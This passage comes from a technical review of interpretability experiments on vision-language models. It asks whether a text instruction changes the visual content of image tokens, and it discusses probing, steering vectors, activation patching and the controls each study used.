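The interaction is now (−0.4, 0.8), although the instruction added the same vector to both photos. Decoder layers normalise hidden states before attention and again before the feed-forward network, so an interaction like this can appear from the first layer. Attention has the same effect, since an image token's query depends on the picture and determines how strongly the token attends to the instruction.

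One way to check this is to repeat the experiment with two irrelevant texts that shift the image tokens by about as much as the original texts do. If their interaction is equally large, nonlinearity is enough to explain the result. A stronger test is to predict the direction of the effect in advance. For example, asking about the cat should increase a measure of cat features more in photo $A$ than in photo $B$, and asking about the television should not.

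### Four readings of a difference

A difference that remains after these controls could have any of four explanations, and more than one may apply. Information from the instruction's text may have ended up in the image positions. The instruction may have added a general signal that a task is present. The image tokens may represent the picture differently. They may also represent it differently in a way that the answer depends on.

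Among published studies, *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) comes closest to separating them. The study tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B with the text before the image, so the instruction can change image tokens from decoder layer 1. Most of the pictures contained two or three coloured shapes, with no colour or shape repeated within a picture.

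Image tokens may differ between questions because they have copied words from the instruction, such as "cat" from "What is the cat doing?" If so, a classifier should also be able to identify the question from the tokens of a blank image. Q-Formers have the same problem because their queries can carry the instruction's words into the decoder. Another test uses instructions that don't name the object they concern, so the tokens can't copy its name.

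Song and colleagues ran an experiment of this second kind. They asked questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" and trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the object being asked about from a third object, using only the image tokens that covered each object. The question named neither object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. The model had to combine the question with the layout of the picture to mark the right object, so copied words are unlikely to explain the result. The late rise is also consistent with layer 1 receiving only separate words.

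Two other tasks are less conclusive. In "How many shapes are red in the image?", image tokens on red objects might respond to the word "red" even without a task. Song and colleagues tested three control prompts: an empty prompt, a description of every object, and a description of objects that weren't in the picture. Accuracy was at chance for all three, and Song and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning an object isn't enough. But none of these prompts singles out one object in the picture, so no classifier could have done better than chance. A better control would be a sentence that mentions red without asking about it.

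**A general shift.** If the instruction mainly adds a signal that a task is present, the difference should be much the same for all image tokens, pictures and questions. A researcher can estimate this shift by averaging the difference between the instruction and a neutral text over many pictures and questions, then subtract it and see what remains. Such a shift would produce a cosine well below 1 with CKA near 1. Song and colleagues' classifier can't be responding to such a shift, because it has to distinguish two objects in the same picture under the same question.

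Showing that an instruction changed the visual content of image tokens requires a measure of what the tokens represent that doesn't come from the instruction. Song and colleagues built one from 1,000 images without any text. For each shape and colour, they averaged the image tokens of all objects with that attribute and subtracted the average over all objects. If $c$ is the resulting vector for "heart", the dot product $h \cdot c$ indicates how strongly an object's token $h$ represents a heart.

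They then compared two prompts across 5,000 images: "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" and the same sentence with "color" in place of "shape". Relative to a description of the objects, the shape prompt mainly strengthened each object's own shape in the image tokens, and the colour prompt its own colour. Neither prompt names a particular shape or colour, so the tokens can't have copied the answer from it. The prompts differ by only one word, so length can't explain the different effects.

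This is good evidence that the instruction changed visual content in these models, but it doesn't establish that the tokens became more accurate. An image token could represent "heart" more strongly without making hearts easier to tell from other shapes. The tests by Liu and colleagues, which used the tokens to match points and divide up street scenes, measure accuracy more directly.

Divergence can reflect content that the model uses to answer. Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's tokens when the question was about that object and when it wasn't. They added this vector to other objects' tokens or subtracted it from the correct object's tokens, in blocks of 15 layers. The model's answer changed as intended in about 60% of counting trials and nearly all trials of the other two tasks, much more often than with random vectors of the same length. The vectors also worked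 on photographs and mostly transferred between tasks, though those from the spatial task worked poorly for counting. In a separate test, removing the change in shape or colour features made the models less confident in their answers.

Adding a vector shows that the answer can respond to it. But the researchers chose the strength and layers that worked best, so the intervention may be stronger than any change the instruction normally causes. Removing the change that the instruction itself causes comes closer to testing whether the model normally uses it.

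The most direct test is to patch image tokens from one instruction's run into the other's. During a run with $q_2$, the experimenter replaces

$$h_i^{\ell}(I,q_2) \;\leftarrow\; h_i^{\ell}(I,q_1) \quad \text{for every image position } i$$

and lets the model finish. The picture is the same in both runs, unlike in the experiments by Salazar and colleagues, who kept the question and changed the picture. In an image-first causal decoder, the answer can't change, as with the cached image tokens described earlier.

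Patching a single layer isn't enough in an instruction-first prompt, because the image tokens can attend to $q_2$ again in the next layer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) instead replaces the image's keys and values in every layer with those from another picture and keeps the text's own. The same method works for two instructions if they have the same number of tokens, so that the image occupies the same positions in both runs.

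A second problem, noted earlier for prefix masks, is that the image tokens may carry misleading information from the other question. Placing the question both before and after the image reduces this risk. The experimenter would swap only the image's keys and values, leaving the final copy of the question in place. Because that copy must process the swapped image, the experimenter should recompute its hidden states instead of restoring them from the original run.

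The experimenter should patch in image tokens computed with a paraphrase of the correct question, as well as tokens computed with another question and with a neutral instruction. If accuracy stays high with the paraphrase and drops with the others, the answer depends on something specific to what the question asks. To test whether it is visual, the experimenter could patch only the component along vectors like those of Song and colleagues, which come from pictures without text.

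The choice of score can also affect the conclusion. In one test by Salazar and colleagues with simple shapes, the restoration score was only 0.08, although the model ranked the correct position first among the allowed answers in every case. It had given most of the probability to words outside the list, such as "center". Reporting both the unrestricted probabilities and the choice among the allowed answers would reveal this discrepancy. If patching has no effect, the model may still normally use the image tokens' adapted content but also have the same information elsewhere, as Salazar and colleagues found when they blocked other routes.

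### Comparisons that recorded text positions

Other studies have compared instructions layer by layer on fixed images without recording the image tokens. Their results can be sound and still provide no evidence about whether the instruction changed those tokens.

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the breed of dog in a photo. Every training prompt used the question "Does this image show an animal?" with an instruction to answer yes or no. They then tested the same classifiers on slightly different prompts. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, and accuracy recovered in later layers. When they changed the required answer from "yes" or "no" to "1" or "0", accuracy instead rose from layer 12 to 15 and then fell.

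Yu and Lee divide the 32 layers into four stages:

| Layers of LLaVA-1.5 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Visual grounding |
| 5–11 | Combining the image with the wording |
| 12–15 | Reasoning about the answer |
| 16 and above | Formatting the answer |

They found the same order of stages in Qwen2-VL, with fewer layers for grounding and more for reasoning.

LLaVA-1.5's template puts the image before the question, so its image tokens were identical for every version of the question, in all 32 layers. The classifiers received only the hidden state of the last prompt token, so the stages describe what reaches that token. "Combining the image with the wording" can't mean that the image tokens adapt to the words, although a reader could easily take it that way.

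Accuracy can also drop without any loss or change in the information about the breed. If the new wording added the same vector to the last token for every photo, it could move all the photos across the classifier's boundaries while leaving the breeds just as easy to separate. CKA would still be 1. Training a new classifier for each wording would distinguish a shift like this from a loss of information.

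In *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)*, Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025) compared ten instructions in three models, ranging from writing a caption to naming the dominant colour. They used hidden states from each layer to predict brain activity in four people who had viewed the same photos in a scanner. They describe the results as "instruction-specific representations", and also found that most of the brain activity that one instruction's hidden states could explain was explained by another's.

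The hidden states were averages over the words each model generated. A caption and the name of a colour contain different words, so their hidden states would differ even if the image vectors were identical. The caption baseline, which used CLIP's text encoder on captions written by people, predicted brain activity about as well as the three models did, so a good description of a photo may be enough to produce much of this result.

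Oota and colleagues suggest that the large overlap between instructions leaves room for models to separate tasks better. But the people in the scanner weren't following those instructions, so the brain data for each photo were the same whichever instruction the model received. We should expect substantial overlap when every set of features has to predict the same recordings.

Dai and colleagues designed InstructBLIP's Q-Former so that the model's image tokens can depend on the instruction. IDEFICS, another of the three models, is based on Flamingo, which passes information only from image to text, so its image vectors are the same for every instruction. Recording both models' image vectors under the ten instructions would show a difference in InstructBLIP, and should show none in IDEFICS if it keeps Flamingo's one-way design.
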